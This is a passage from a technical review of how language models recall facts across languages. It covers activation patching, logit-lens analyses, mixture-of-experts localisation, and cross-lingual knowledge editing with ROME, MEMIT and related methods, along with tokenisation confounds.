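| Arabic | 39.5 | 65.7 | 31.9 | 40.1 | 52.8 | 1.9 |

The "París" columns are based on few examples in some languages, such as 46 pairs for Korean in XGLM. The rates also vary widely, and in Vietnamese, EuroLLM rarely showed a stage where the relation was present but the output language was not.

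mT5 hardly ever showed that stage in any language. Fierro and colleagues conclude that in mT5 the relation and the language reach the last token at about the same time. They suggest that its decoder has no reason to collect them in stages, because it has access to the same finished encoder output at every layer. The last token of a GPT-type model draws on words whose own vectors are still changing.

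A function vector makes a model carry out a task on whatever input it has. Earlier work used the term for the averaged output of particular attention heads, while Fierro and colleagues use it for the whole vector at the last token. This vector acts like the instruction "name the capital, in English", which later layers carry out on the subject of the recipient query. An English instruction can therefore retrieve "Berlin" from a subject written as "Alemania", which is evidence that both the relation and the subject are interchangeable across languages. In some languages, copying in the English relation made the right answer more likely than the query's own wording did.

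English was the source language in all of these experiments, so a tendency to fall back on English after any disturbance could also explain "Berlin". When Schut and colleagues mixed activations for the same fact from two languages, accuracy stayed between the two languages' accuracies, but the models leaned towards answering in English. Patching from Turkish into Spanish would test this explanation, as would a control from *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), which patches in random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A fallback on English would not explain the Spanish answer "París", however.

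### English words in the middle layers

*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) examines the same process with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a vector from an earlier layer to show which words the model would rank highest there. The study used KLAR with LLaMA2-7B, whose training text was 89.7% English, and BLOOM-560M, whose training text was 31.3% English. At each layer, it tracked the rank of the correct answer in the query language and the rank of its English equivalent.

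The English version of the answer and the version in the query's language both began to rise in rank around layer 12 in LLaMA2 and layer 15 in BLOOM. At layer 28 in LLaMA2 and layer 19 in BLOOM, the English version began to fall while the other kept rising.

Wang and colleagues also measured how similar the last token's vectors were in two languages. The similarity peaked at about 0.8 in the middle layers, even for English and Arabic. That could reflect the wording, since every KLAR prompt ends with a version of "The answer is:". They therefore compared three kinds of query pair, each with one query in one language and one in another:

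- Pairs about different relations, such as the capital of Canada and the official language of Spain, became less similar from around layer 9.
- Pairs with the same relation but different answers, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain, became less similar from layer 12 in LLaMA2 and layer 15 in BLOOM.
- Pairs about the same fact stayed similar until layer 28 in LLaMA2 and layer 19 in BLOOM.

The high similarity in the middle layers therefore depends on the relation and then on the particular fact, which a shared ending cannot explain.

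The language of the words that the logit lens shows in these layers depends on the model. With Chinese queries, the words were mostly English in LLaMA2 but a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages in BLOOM. Schut and colleagues found a similar contrast in generated sentences. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared in an earlier layer for 41% of words in Aya, the more multilingual model, and 71% in Gemma. This happened mainly with nouns and verbs. In Aya and Llama, it happened much less with words such as prepositions.

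These results do not show that a model uses English as an intermediate step. The logit lens can only describe a vector using words from the vocabulary. If a model represents the concept of water in a form shared by all its languages, the nearest word may still be "water" because English dominated the training text.

### Recall in English, then translation

Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) propose in *Paths Not Taken* that the model uses its English recall mechanism for queries in other languages, then translates the result in the last layers. They tested this in one model, Llama-3.2-3B, with 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish.

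The model got 508 of the 2,385 non-English queries right. The English answer was the top word in the logit lens at layer 21 for 385 of these, but not for the other 123 (24%). The true share could be higher or lower, because an English answer in second place counts as missing, while an answer such as "piano", which French and Spanish spell the same way, counts as English.

Among the 1,877 wrong answers, 407 had the right English answer ranked first at layer 21. Lu and colleagues treat these as translation errors and the other 1,470 as failures of recall. Wang and colleagues instead identify the change of language as the main point of failure. When LLaMA2 had to name the capital of Canada in Chinese, for example, its middle layers favoured "Ottawa", but it answered with the Chinese name for Toronto. The findings may differ because Wang and colleagues examined queries that the model gets right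 in English, while Lu and colleagues also included facts that it gets wrong in English.

To repair translation errors, Lu and colleagues compared factual queries with prompts that ask the model to translate the answer word. The model translated 56.1% of the words correctly but answered only 21.3% of the factual queries. Both tasks relied on MLPs in the last layers, but the average similarity between their neuron activations was only 0.5. The researchers averaged the last token's vector over each kind of prompt and took the difference:

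$$\Delta = \bar{h}_{\text{translation}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}$$

When the correct English answer was present, the model turned it into the correct final answer 39.6% of the time. Adding $\Delta$ to the last token of the factual query at layer 21 raised this to 67.7%. Chinese, Japanese and Korean gained the most.

A second vector addresses the failures of recall. The English word for the relation ("religion", for example) was the top word at the last token in layer 16 for 43.3% of English queries, but for only 32.7% of queries in other languages. Giving the model five worked examples narrowed this gap. Lu and colleagues averaged the last token's vector over prompts with such examples, across all relations and languages, then doubled the result and added it at layer 3. The relation then reached the last token more often, and the model produced more correct English answers in its middle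 layers.

Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and by 37.6 points in the lowest-performing language. This was better than prompting the model to translate the question into English, answer it and translate back, but worse than including five worked examples in the prompt.

The gains alone are weak evidence for an English route. The recall vector comes from prompts in every language and may just signal that the task is to answer a factual question. The translation vector also increased the number of correct English answers in the middle layers, so it does more than improve translation.

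Lu and colleagues also ran a more direct test on attention heads. For each relation, they switched off the five heads that mattered most in English while the model answered queries in other languages. This clearly worsened performance on queries the model had answered correctly but had little effect on those it had answered wrongly. After they added the recall vector, switching off the heads also worsened performance on the queries it had answered wrongly. The same heads therefore contribute to recall in several languages. Switching off five heads that matter as much for an unrelated relation would show how specific this effect is. Even a specific effect would not show whether the heads' output is English or shared by all the languages.

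### Answer first or language first

In all these accounts, the middle stage of recall is shared across languages, the final stage depends on the output language, and late MLPs matter. In Llama-3.2-3B, restoring a late MLP recovered 9.8% of the lost probability on average, compared with 2.7% for attention.

The English-route account might explain why Fierro and colleagues found that MLPs write the answer in most languages but attention does so in English. They tested for the answer in the language of the query, so if an attention head retrieves "Germany" and a later MLP turns it into "Alemania", the test detects only the MLP's contribution. Testing for the English answer to Spanish queries would show whether attention retrieves the fact in both languages.

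The accounts differ on the order. In the patching experiments, the output language reaches the last token before the answer does. In the logit lens, the answer appears first, often in English, and only later in the language the query requires. Both could be true of the same model, because a vector might already encode Japanese as the output language while the logit lens still decodes the answer as an English word.

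The studies also used different models, and none of the patching experiments patched from a query in another language. Copying the last token's activation from a Japanese query into an English query about a different country, in Llama-3.2-3B, would test the order directly. Patching at some layers will produce the English query's answer in Japanese if the language reaches the last token first, or the Japanese query's answer in English if the answer does.

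That experiment could not distinguish an English word from a shared concept that lies close to one, but a test with ambiguous English words might. German calls the country Georgia "Georgien" but the US state "Georgia". A model that translates from the English word should confuse the two in German more often than it confuses places whose English names differ. Schut and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for a bias towards English. Vectors that steer a sentence towards a topic worked best when they came from English text, even if the output was in another language. A fully neutral space should not favour one language, although vectors from the better-trained language may just be cleaner.

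### Using disagreement between languages to find experts

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which replace each MLP with smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few for each token. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) studied GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which both have 128 experts per layer and pick eight per token.

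They put each question to the model in 12 to 42 languages and compared the router's choices in languages where the answer was right with those where it was wrong. They selected an expert if the router gave it significantly more weight when the answer was right. To avoid experts with a more general function, they left out the first and last layers, excluded experts that were prominent in many questions, and subtracted each expert's average weight in the language of the question. This left at most 25 experts per question, out of about 6,000.

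They then switched off these experts and asked the question again. The table gives the percentage of right answers that became wrong.

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts found for this question | 48.0 | 35.5 |
| Experts found for another question | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| The same number of random experts | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The comparison with experts from another question is a strong control. If the method mainly found experts for well-resourced languages, or for answering questions in general, intervening on the other question's experts should have done far more damage. After the intervention, GLM could no longer answer 69 of the 381 questions correctly in any language.

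This is evidence that several languages rely on the same experts for a fact, but the result is partly built into the method, which selects experts that the successful languages have in common. The researchers also tested the experts on the same questions and languages they had used to select them. Selecting experts in one group of languages and switching them off in another would be a better test of transfer.

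Bandarkar and colleagues say their method identifies experts that matter for retrieving a fact, which may not be the ones that store it. Making the router favour these experts in every language did not help, perhaps because earlier layers had not supplied the input they needed. The experts for a single question were spread over many layers. Switching them off was much less effective when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of the languages. The method therefore works best for facts the model recalls unreliably, whereas causal tracing usually covers facts the model gets right.

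In about 4% of cases, a wrong answer became right after the researchers switched off the experts. They suggest that the model can sometimes reach a fact by another route. It may also do so when its original answer was right, and switching off an important expert would then appear to have no effect.

### More than one route to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for such alternative routes in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For an English query such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they searched for a small set of layers that could process the name well enough to produce "German". The layers in the set passed their output directly to one another. The layers in between received activations from a query about someone else, such as Bill Gates, so they could not contribute the right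 information.

On average, LLaMA finished processing the name by layer 4.6 and Qwen by layer 8.0. When the researchers let the search continue into later layers, they found a different set that also worked for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer, finishing around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the facts, the first part of one route worked with the last part of another.

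Hochman and colleagues caution that the model may never use these alternatives without intervention. The tests were only in English, so they do not show that the model uses different routes for different languages. But they do show that one model can retrieve the same fact in several ways, which matters when interpreting average traces.

Suppose a model has one route that peaks at layer 6 and another that peaks at layer 14:

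| Fact | Peak in English | Peak in Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Canada | Layer 6 | Layer 14 |
| Currency of Brazil | Layer 14 | Layer 6 |

The English and Finnish traces are identical when averaged over both facts, even though the model recalls each fact by a different route in each language. Researchers could detect this difference by comparing the English and Finnish traces for each fact and checking whether they are more alike than traces for different facts.

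Such a comparison also needs a baseline from within one language. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing places the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the English wording. This is a single fact, but if such shifts are common, a gap of four layers between English and Finnish would be weak evidence of a difference between the languages. mParaRel has several wordings for each relation, so it could be used to measure how much traces vary within a language.

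The height and spread of a peak matter as well as its location. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary GPT-type models with models that fill in masked words over several steps. The traces peaked in the same place, but the peak was weaker in the masked models, which suggests that recall is more spread out in those models. Peaks also tend to be sharper for facts a model is more confident about, so the study compared facts with similar confidence. Comparisons between languages need the same precaution, because models are often less confident outside English.

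The form of the query may also matter. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that a fact can have encodings that are specific to one task and both necessary and sufficient for it, and concludes that models organise factual storage partly by task format. This differs from simple redundancy, in which any copy of the fact would work for any task. KLAR uses questions and mParaRel uses unfinished statements, so format could explain some of the differences between the studies.

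Similar traces can also arise without shared storage. If one network had separate English and Finnish stores at the same depth, its average traces would look alike in both languages, just as Zhang and colleagues found similar steps in two separate models.

The patching results of Fierro and colleagues are stronger evidence of sharing than the traces, because they depend on what the activations contain and not only on where they matter. But they don't show whether the model stores a fact once or separately for each language either. Suppose some neurons add the information that the capital is Berlin to the vector for "Germany", and different neurons add it, in the same direction, to the vector for "Alemania". An English instruction would then retrieve "Berlin" from both, even though the model stores the fact twice. Knowledge editing tests storage more directly because it changes the weights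 behind an answer.

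## Editing a fact in one language and asking in another

If a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower once for all its languages, editing that fact in English should also change the answer in German and Japanese. Researchers can test this with locate-and-edit methods, which change weights in the MLP layers identified by causal tracing so that the model gives a new object for a given subject.

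### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing, edits a single layer. It treats the MLP's second matrix, $W$, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key $k$ is the list of neuron values at the last token of the subject, and the value $Wk$ is what the MLP adds to the residual stream there. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME first searches for a value $v^*$ that makes the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". It then adds the following to $W$, so that $k$ yields $v^*$:

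$$\Delta W = r\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1} k}, \qquad r = v^* - Wk$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys in a large body of ordinary text, and its inverse keeps the change small for common keys. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit also confines the change to directions in which existing keys have almost no component.

A German query about the tower has a different key, $k_2$. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, derive how much of a ROME edit reaches it. The edited layer adds $\alpha r$ at that token, where

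$$\alpha = \frac{k^\top C^{-1} k_2}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

For the English key itself, $\alpha$ is 1. The table shows how one edit affects five queries, using invented numbers and keys with only three entries. $C$ is the identity matrix, so $\alpha$ for the German query is (2×1 + 1×1 + 0×1)/(2² + 1²) = 0.6.

| Query after the edit | Key | $\alpha$ | Probability of Rome | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
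| "The Eiffel Tower is in" | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" | (2, 0.5, 1) | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "Der Eiffelturm steht in" (German) | (1, 1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| "エッフェル塔がある都市は" (Japanese) | (0, 1, 2) | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| "The Louvre is in" | (1, −2, 1) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

The edit changes the model's answer to the prompt used for the edit and to a paraphrase of it, but not its answer about the Louvre. A full test would also ask about the Louvre in German and Japanese, because an edit that moved every Paris landmark to Rome in those languages would otherwise look like perfect transfer.

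Whether the edit counts as having carried over to German depends on how success is scored. Many studies count a success whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one, so the German query passes with a margin of only 0.05. Some unedited models already prefer the new, false answer for part of the test set, so their success rate is above zero before any edit.

### From Catalan to English, and from English to Japanese

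In *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT in Catalan to rewrite 1,000 facts in Aguila-7B, a model that handles Catalan and English. Judged by success rate, the edits seem to transfer almost completely, with success rising from 25.5% to 97.4% in Catalan and from 26.5% to 88.8% in English. The average margin shows a larger gap between the languages, rising from about −7 percentage points in both to 67 in Catalan and only 32 in English. Transfer was also weaker for subjects whose tokens differ between the two languages.

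After editing in one language, they trained classifiers on single attention heads to tell the new answers from the old ones in the other language, and the best classifiers were right about 80% of the time. Adding learned corrections to 16 heads raised the English margin from 32 to 44 points. Corrections learned on one set of facts also helped with a different set, so they probably make the model rely more on edited facts in general. An edit can therefore reach a second language but have only a weak effect on the answer.

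Edits made in English transfer less well to languages more distant from English. *MEMLA* (2024) tested English edits in eleven other languages. The table gives success scores for six languages and four methods. MEND is an older method that learns how to change the weights, while IKE doesn't change the weights and puts the new fact in the prompt.

| Method | English | French | German | Polish | Russian | Japanese |
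|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 83.2 | 75.5 | 68.5 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.9 | 75.6 | 59.1 | 56.3 |
| MEND | 35.3 | 40.2 | 44.0 | 46.6 | 49.7 | 50.7 |
| IKE | 99.5 | 93.8 | 97.3 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 93.3 |

ROME's English edits probably hardly transferred to Japanese, even though ROME scored 53.8% there. MEND scored 50.7% in Japanese although its edits mostly failed in English, and an edit that fails in English is unlikely to work in Japanese. This suggests that about half of the Japanese items pass without any transfer.

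An inability to express the answer in Japanese can't explain this, because the IKE scores show that the model could answer in Japanese when given the new fact in English. *Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing* (2023) builds on the same idea by looking up the relevant fact, whatever its language, and adding it to the prompt.

Verma and colleagues found a similar drop in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. With AlphaEdit, English edits succeeded 97.0% of the time in English and 89.6% in German, but only 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu.

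### Chinese facts in CLM-Bench

Most multilingual editing benchmarks are translations of English sets, which introduces errors and a Western bias. *CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) starts from Chinese instead. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, drafted facts in 24 areas such as Chinese literature, along with English versions, and human reviewers corrected them. The final set has 1,010 facts, each with a false answer to edit into the model being tested.

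Hu and colleagues edited 1,000 facts at a time in four models. The table gives the percentage of answer tokens that Llama-3-8B got right after editing with MEMIT and with PMET, a related method.

| Method | Language of the edit | Tested in Chinese | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Chinese | 63.2 | 19.6 |
| MEMIT | English | 44.4 | 75.5 |
| PMET | Chinese | 41.8 | 19.5 |
| PMET | English | 43.2 | 19.6 |

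Edits in either language probably had almost no effect on answers in the other, which supports Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the two languages' edits work independently. With MEMIT, English edits score 44.4% when tested in Chinese, and Chinese edits score 19.6% when tested in English. This gap probably reflects how the model scores without any editing, which we estimate at about 43% in Chinese and 20% in English. The estimate comes from PMET, whose scores barely depend on the language of the edit, probably because its edits had almost no effect. Hu and colleagues report no unedited baseline that would confirm this.

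### Script, language family and direction

Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, used editing to measure how much 13 languages share representations. In each language, they took 500 facts that a model answered correctly, replaced the answers with false ones, and counted how often a successful edit also produced the false answer in another language. The model had to generate that answer itself, so without transfer the score should be close to zero.

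Edits transferred best between languages with the same script. The highest average for these pairs was 37.6%, in Mistral-7B, compared with 8.4%, in BLOOM-7B, for languages with different scripts. ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning gave similar patterns. Overlap in the facts a model could recall in two languages was a poor predictor of transfer between them. In most of the models, facts recalled in one of Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic were often recalled in the others too, yet edits rarely transferred between these languages.

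Script and language family are hard to separate in these results, because the three languages written in Cyrillic (Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian) are all Slavic. The same problem affects MLaKE, a benchmark in English, French, German, Chinese and Japanese. According to the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), edits in MLaKE generalise better within a language family, but its three European languages also share an alphabet.

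Polish is a better test of whether alphabet or ancestry matters, because it is Slavic like Russian but uses the Latin alphabet. In *MEMLA*, English edits made with MEMIT scored 75.6% in Polish and 59.1% in Russian. Neither language is closer to English by descent, so the alphabet is the more likely explanation. Similarly, English edits made with AlphaEdit did about equally well in Hindi, which is distantly related to English, and Chinese, which is unrelated.

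Script cannot be the whole explanation. Ifergan and colleagues report relatively high transfer between Hindi and Bengali in BLOOM and Mistral, and they count both languages as using the Devanagari script. Bengali has its own script, so this result is evidence that edits can transfer between related languages written in different scripts. In BLOOM, 28% of Italian edits also transferred to Hindi. Editing facts in Hindi and testing them in Urdu would be informative, since the two languages are very similar in speech but use different scripts.

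Word structure may matter as well. *Breaking Boundaries* (2024) reports that ROME and MEMIT have trouble with languages that build long words from many parts. However, the Indian languages in that study also have much less training text than the European ones.

The direction of editing has no clear effect. In a version of Mistral further trained on Hebrew and English, 10% of Hebrew edits carried over to English and 6% of English edits carried over to Hebrew, a small difference between two low figures. Comparisons of direction are also misleading if edits fail in the language they were made in. Chinese MEMIT edits in Mistral-7B scored only 7.0% in Chinese on CLM-Bench, so their results in English provide little evidence about transfer. Ifergan and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only successful edits.

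### Different keys or different values

Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes from Chinese and English edits and found them nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.03 to 0.04. They conclude that knowledge in the two languages is stored in separate subspaces.

Their other measurements fit this conclusion less well. They call the neurons that changed most "largely disjoint" because the Jaccard similarity stayed below 0.32, but two sets with a similarity of 0.32 share nearly half of their neurons. They also found that editing in both languages at once gave almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes. MEMIT's formula makes any edits add up in nearly this way when their keys are few compared with the ordinary keys in $C$, so this is weak evidence about languages.

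The low cosine similarity is ambiguous too. When MEMIT changes one fact, the weight change at each layer combines a key part with a value part. The cosine between two such changes is the product of the cosines of their parts. If the English and Chinese edits had a cosine of 0.2 for both keys and values, the cosine between the weight changes would be 0.04.

Verma and colleagues separate the two parts. For each fact, they compare the change $r_1$ that an English edit writes with the change $r_2$ that an edit made directly in the other language would write. They split $r_2$ into $\gamma r_1$, which lies along the English change, and a remainder $r_2^\perp$ at right angles to it. Since the English edit delivers $\alpha r_1$, the relative size of what is missing is

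$$\frac{\lVert r_2 - \alpha r_1\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_2^\perp\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}$$

For German at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average $\alpha$ is 0.21, $\gamma$ is 0.47 and the relative length of the remainder is 0.91, which makes the first term about 0.07 and the second about 0.83. Adjusting the strength of the English edit cannot supply the second part.

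Verma and colleagues trained the model to give the same subject similar vectors in different languages, then repeated the ROME edits to see whether better-matched keys would help.

| English edits tested in | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ before training | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| $\alpha$ after training | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Remainder before training | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
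| Remainder after training | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Success before training (%) | 72.6 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 33.6 |
| Success after training (%) | 61.2 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 39.5 |

Much more of the edit now reached each language, but success rose only in Urdu and Chinese, and it fell in German. Similar keys are therefore not enough for an edit to transfer. Verma and colleagues conclude that the remainder is the main obstacle.

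But the remainder does not explain the differences between languages. Before the training, it was slightly larger for German than for Urdu, although edits carried over to German far more often. An English edit also doesn't have to reproduce the change that a German edit would make, because many different values could lead the model to answer "Rom". For individual facts, the size of the gap correlated at only 0.11 to 0.22 with how much less effective the English edit was than a direct one.

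The ROME results also call for caution because only 50.8% of edits succeeded in English, a lower rate than in German. If about half of the edits failed in English, the German successes can hardly all be due to transfer. The choice of layer 20 may be partly responsible, as other work edits earlier layers. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, edit layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B, based on causal tracing, and *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

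Sun and colleagues also found that edits in one language can damage earlier edits in another, which should not happen if each language had an entirely separate subspace. Their remedy keeps each new edit from affecting the keys of earlier ones. It raised editing accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points over existing methods, so this interference may be small.

### Tracing does not predict where to edit

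Using edits to test a localisation assumes that a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption in English on 652 facts that GPT-J gets right. They ran causal tracing on each fact, edited it with ROME at one layer at a time, and checked whether edits worked better at the layers where tracing found a strong effect.

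The tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). Edits within layers 4 to 9 also changed many facts that tracing had placed outside those layers.

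ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict and this test is less sensitive. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and changed the goal from inserting a false answer to erasing or strengthening the true one. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

An edit at one layer may override information the model gathers at other layers. Causal tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a normal run, whereas editing shows where a change can alter the answer. Tracing is still useful for choosing which token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens.

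Successful edits at layers 4 to 8 in both English and Chinese therefore do not show that the model stores facts in the same place in both languages, nor does a failed edit at those layers show that the facts are elsewhere. To address the choice of layer, Verma and colleagues picked the layer with the smallest remainder for each of 82 facts. The average remainder was still 0.77 to 0.80, so a badly chosen layer is not the main cause of the mismatch.

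### What an edit reveals about storage

Suppose an edit made in English changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, and the model's German answer changes too. The English and German subjects must then have similar enough keys at the edited layer for the edit to affect both, and the value it writes must work in both languages. This is evidence that the two languages' representations are interchangeable at that layer. The model could still have learned the tower's original location twice, with separate neurons for each language, because a strong edit would override both copies.

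If the Japanese answer doesn't change, there are several possible reasons:

- The Japanese key may differ from the English one at the edited layer, even if both languages draw on the same store in a later layer.
- The edit may reach the Japanese query but promote the English word "Rome" instead of the city, which later layers then fail to turn into Japanese.
- The model may find "Paris" by another route that the edit left intact. Ifergan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have several pathways to an answer.

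The failure reflects how the model stores the fact only if the two languages also have separate stores throughout the network. Verma and colleagues therefore say that their results do not rule out shared representations, and they cite patching experiments by Fierro and colleagues as evidence for such representations.

Researchers can narrow down why an edit fails to transfer. If the edit makes "Rome" more likely after the Japanese query but not the Japanese word for Rome, it has changed only how the model reaches an English answer. Repeating the edit at later layers would show whether the keys become similar there. That seems unlikely for Hindi and Urdu in Llama-3.1-8B, since $\alpha$ stayed below 0.08 at every layer that Verma and colleagues tested.

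Hase and colleagues found that tracing predicted the success of edits that erase a fact no better than that of edits that insert a false one. An erasing edit may suppress the answer without removing the stored fact, so erasing a fact in English and checking whether the Japanese answer survives may not test storage any more directly than inserting a false fact does.

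## Tokenisation and the items that survive filtering

Most of these experiments rely on token positions, such as the last token of the subject or the first token of the answer. A tokeniser keeps frequent words whole and breaks rarer ones into pieces, so the same position can hold a whole name in one language and a fragment in another. Researchers often discard items whose token positions do not match across languages, but the remaining items may not be typical of the language.

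The table shows how three tokenisers split some names and words.

| Word | Language | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | English, German | Hamburg |
| Hambourg | French | Ham + ##bourg |
| reading | English | read + ing |
| al-radar (radar) | Arabic | al-r + ad + ar |
| tafaqad (inspect) | Arabic | taf + qad |
| como (I eat) | Spanish | como |
| meto (I put) | Spanish | met + o |
| conozco (I know) | Spanish | con + oz + co |

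"Hamburg" and "Hambourg" are from the earlier mLAMA example by Kassner and colleagues, in which "##" marks a piece that continues a word. The Spanish verbs come from Gidi and colleagues. "Reading" and the Arabic words, written here in Latin letters, come from *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026), which used a tokeniser trained on equal amounts of text in five languages.

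### Where positions stop matching

When "Hamburg" is one token, a single vector represents the whole name before the first layer. The French "Hambourg" is split into "Ham" and "##bourg", and the model has to combine them first because "##bourg" could also end "Luxembourg". If that takes three layers, and recall of facts about a one-token city peaks at layer 5, recall for the French name may peak at layer 8. The delay would be real, but an English name of several tokens might show it too, so it would not be evidence of a difference between French and English.

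Word endings add another complication. "Germany's capital" is "Saksan pääkaupunki" in Finnish, where the final "n" of "Saksan" marks possession, like the English "'s". If a tokeniser splits the word into "Saks" and "an", the last token of the name also carries part of the query's grammar. The convention of looking at the last subject token does not suit every model either. Fierro and colleagues found that in mT5, whose encoder reads in both directions, restoring the first subject token helped almost as much as restoring the last.

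The first token of the answer can be just as misleading. The capitals of Costa Rica and El Salvador are San José and San Salvador. If both answers begin with the token "San", the recovery formula gives 0/0, as it does for Chinese verbs. A partial overlap is harder to notice. Suppose "Ham" has a probability of 0.30 after a French query, with 0.20 leading to "Hambourg" and 0.10 to "Hamilton". A patch that raises "Ham" to 0.40 may have promoted either city. The first token is less informative about the answer in languages that the tokeniser splits more.

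Patching also needs two prompts that match token by token, apart from the feature under study.

| Verb | Pronoun | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meter (to put) | Yo (I) | met | o | |
| meter | Tú (you) | met | es | |
| conocer (to know) | Yo | con | oz | co |
| conocer | Tú | con | oces | |

Both forms of "meter" begin with "met", after which the model predicts either "o" or "es". The two forms of "conocer" differ from the second token onwards and have different lengths, so no single pair of competing endings captures the contrast.

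### What the filters remove

Gidi and colleagues keep only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token alone, so "meto" and "metes" pass but "conozco" and "conoces" fail. They also drop verbs that the model conjugates wrongly, and they leave a language out of a model's results if fewer than 50 prompts remain. Of the 34 languages they started with, 29 survived in at least one model, while Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh survived in none. They do not report how many items each filter removed, so Welsh, for example, may have dropped out because of its tokenisation or because the models conjugate it badly.

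The filters removed Irish and Welsh, the only Celtic languages in the set. They also removed Slovenian and Ukrainian, but close relatives of both remain. Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish remain too, so the remaining languages do not all resemble English.

The selection of verbs is a greater concern. "Conozco" and "conoces" differ in their stems as well as their endings. A filter that removes such verbs favours those that change only their endings, and a model could plausibly use the same heads to change endings in Spanish, Finnish and Turkish. Suppose a language has 500 verbs, and the model uses heads shared with other languages for the 300 with fixed stems and other heads for the 200 with changing stems. If the filter keeps 240 of the first group and 10 of the second, the model uses shared heads for 96% of the verbs tested but only 60% of all verbs.

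The filter also admits both verbs that are single tokens, such as "como" and "comes", and verbs that split into a stem and an ending, such as "meto". In this prompt format the verb comes right after the pronoun, so the model predicts "como" at the position of "Yo", where the pronoun's vector already is. It predicts the "o" in "meto" at the position of "met", so attention has to bring the information over from the pronoun. A language whose verbs mostly stay whole could therefore get a different map of important heads from one whose verbs split, even if the grammar were the same. Comparing the maps for whole and split verbs within Spanish would show how much this matters.

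Fierro and colleagues filter facts instead, keeping only those the model completes correctly. The table shows how many remain in seven of their eleven languages. They tried the same number of facts on XGLM and EuroLLM.

| Language | Tried, XGLM and EuroLLM | Right, XGLM | Right, EuroLLM | Tried, mT5 | Right, mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,147 | 1,812 | 2,332 | 3,853 | 1,543 |
| Spanish | 4,167 | 1,380 | 1,913 | 3,926 | 1,192 |
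| Russian | 4,133 | 830 | 1,680 | 3,826 | 683 |
| Korean | 1,444 | 116 | 308 | 3,783 | 630 |
| Japanese | 1,790 | 6 | 42 | 4,124 | 358 |
| Hebrew | 4,403 | 13 | 107 | 4,064 | 565 |
| Persian | 4,388 | 7 | 31 | 3,814 | 406 |

EuroLLM got 56% of the English facts right but only 2% of the Japanese ones, which left 42 Japanese facts, too few to analyse. XGLM and EuroLLM were both trained on Japanese, though not on Hebrew or Persian. Part of the Japanese loss probably comes from word order, because both models need queries that end just before the answer. mT5, which can fill a gap anywhere in a query, got 9% of the Japanese facts right even though it did worse than EuroLLM in English.

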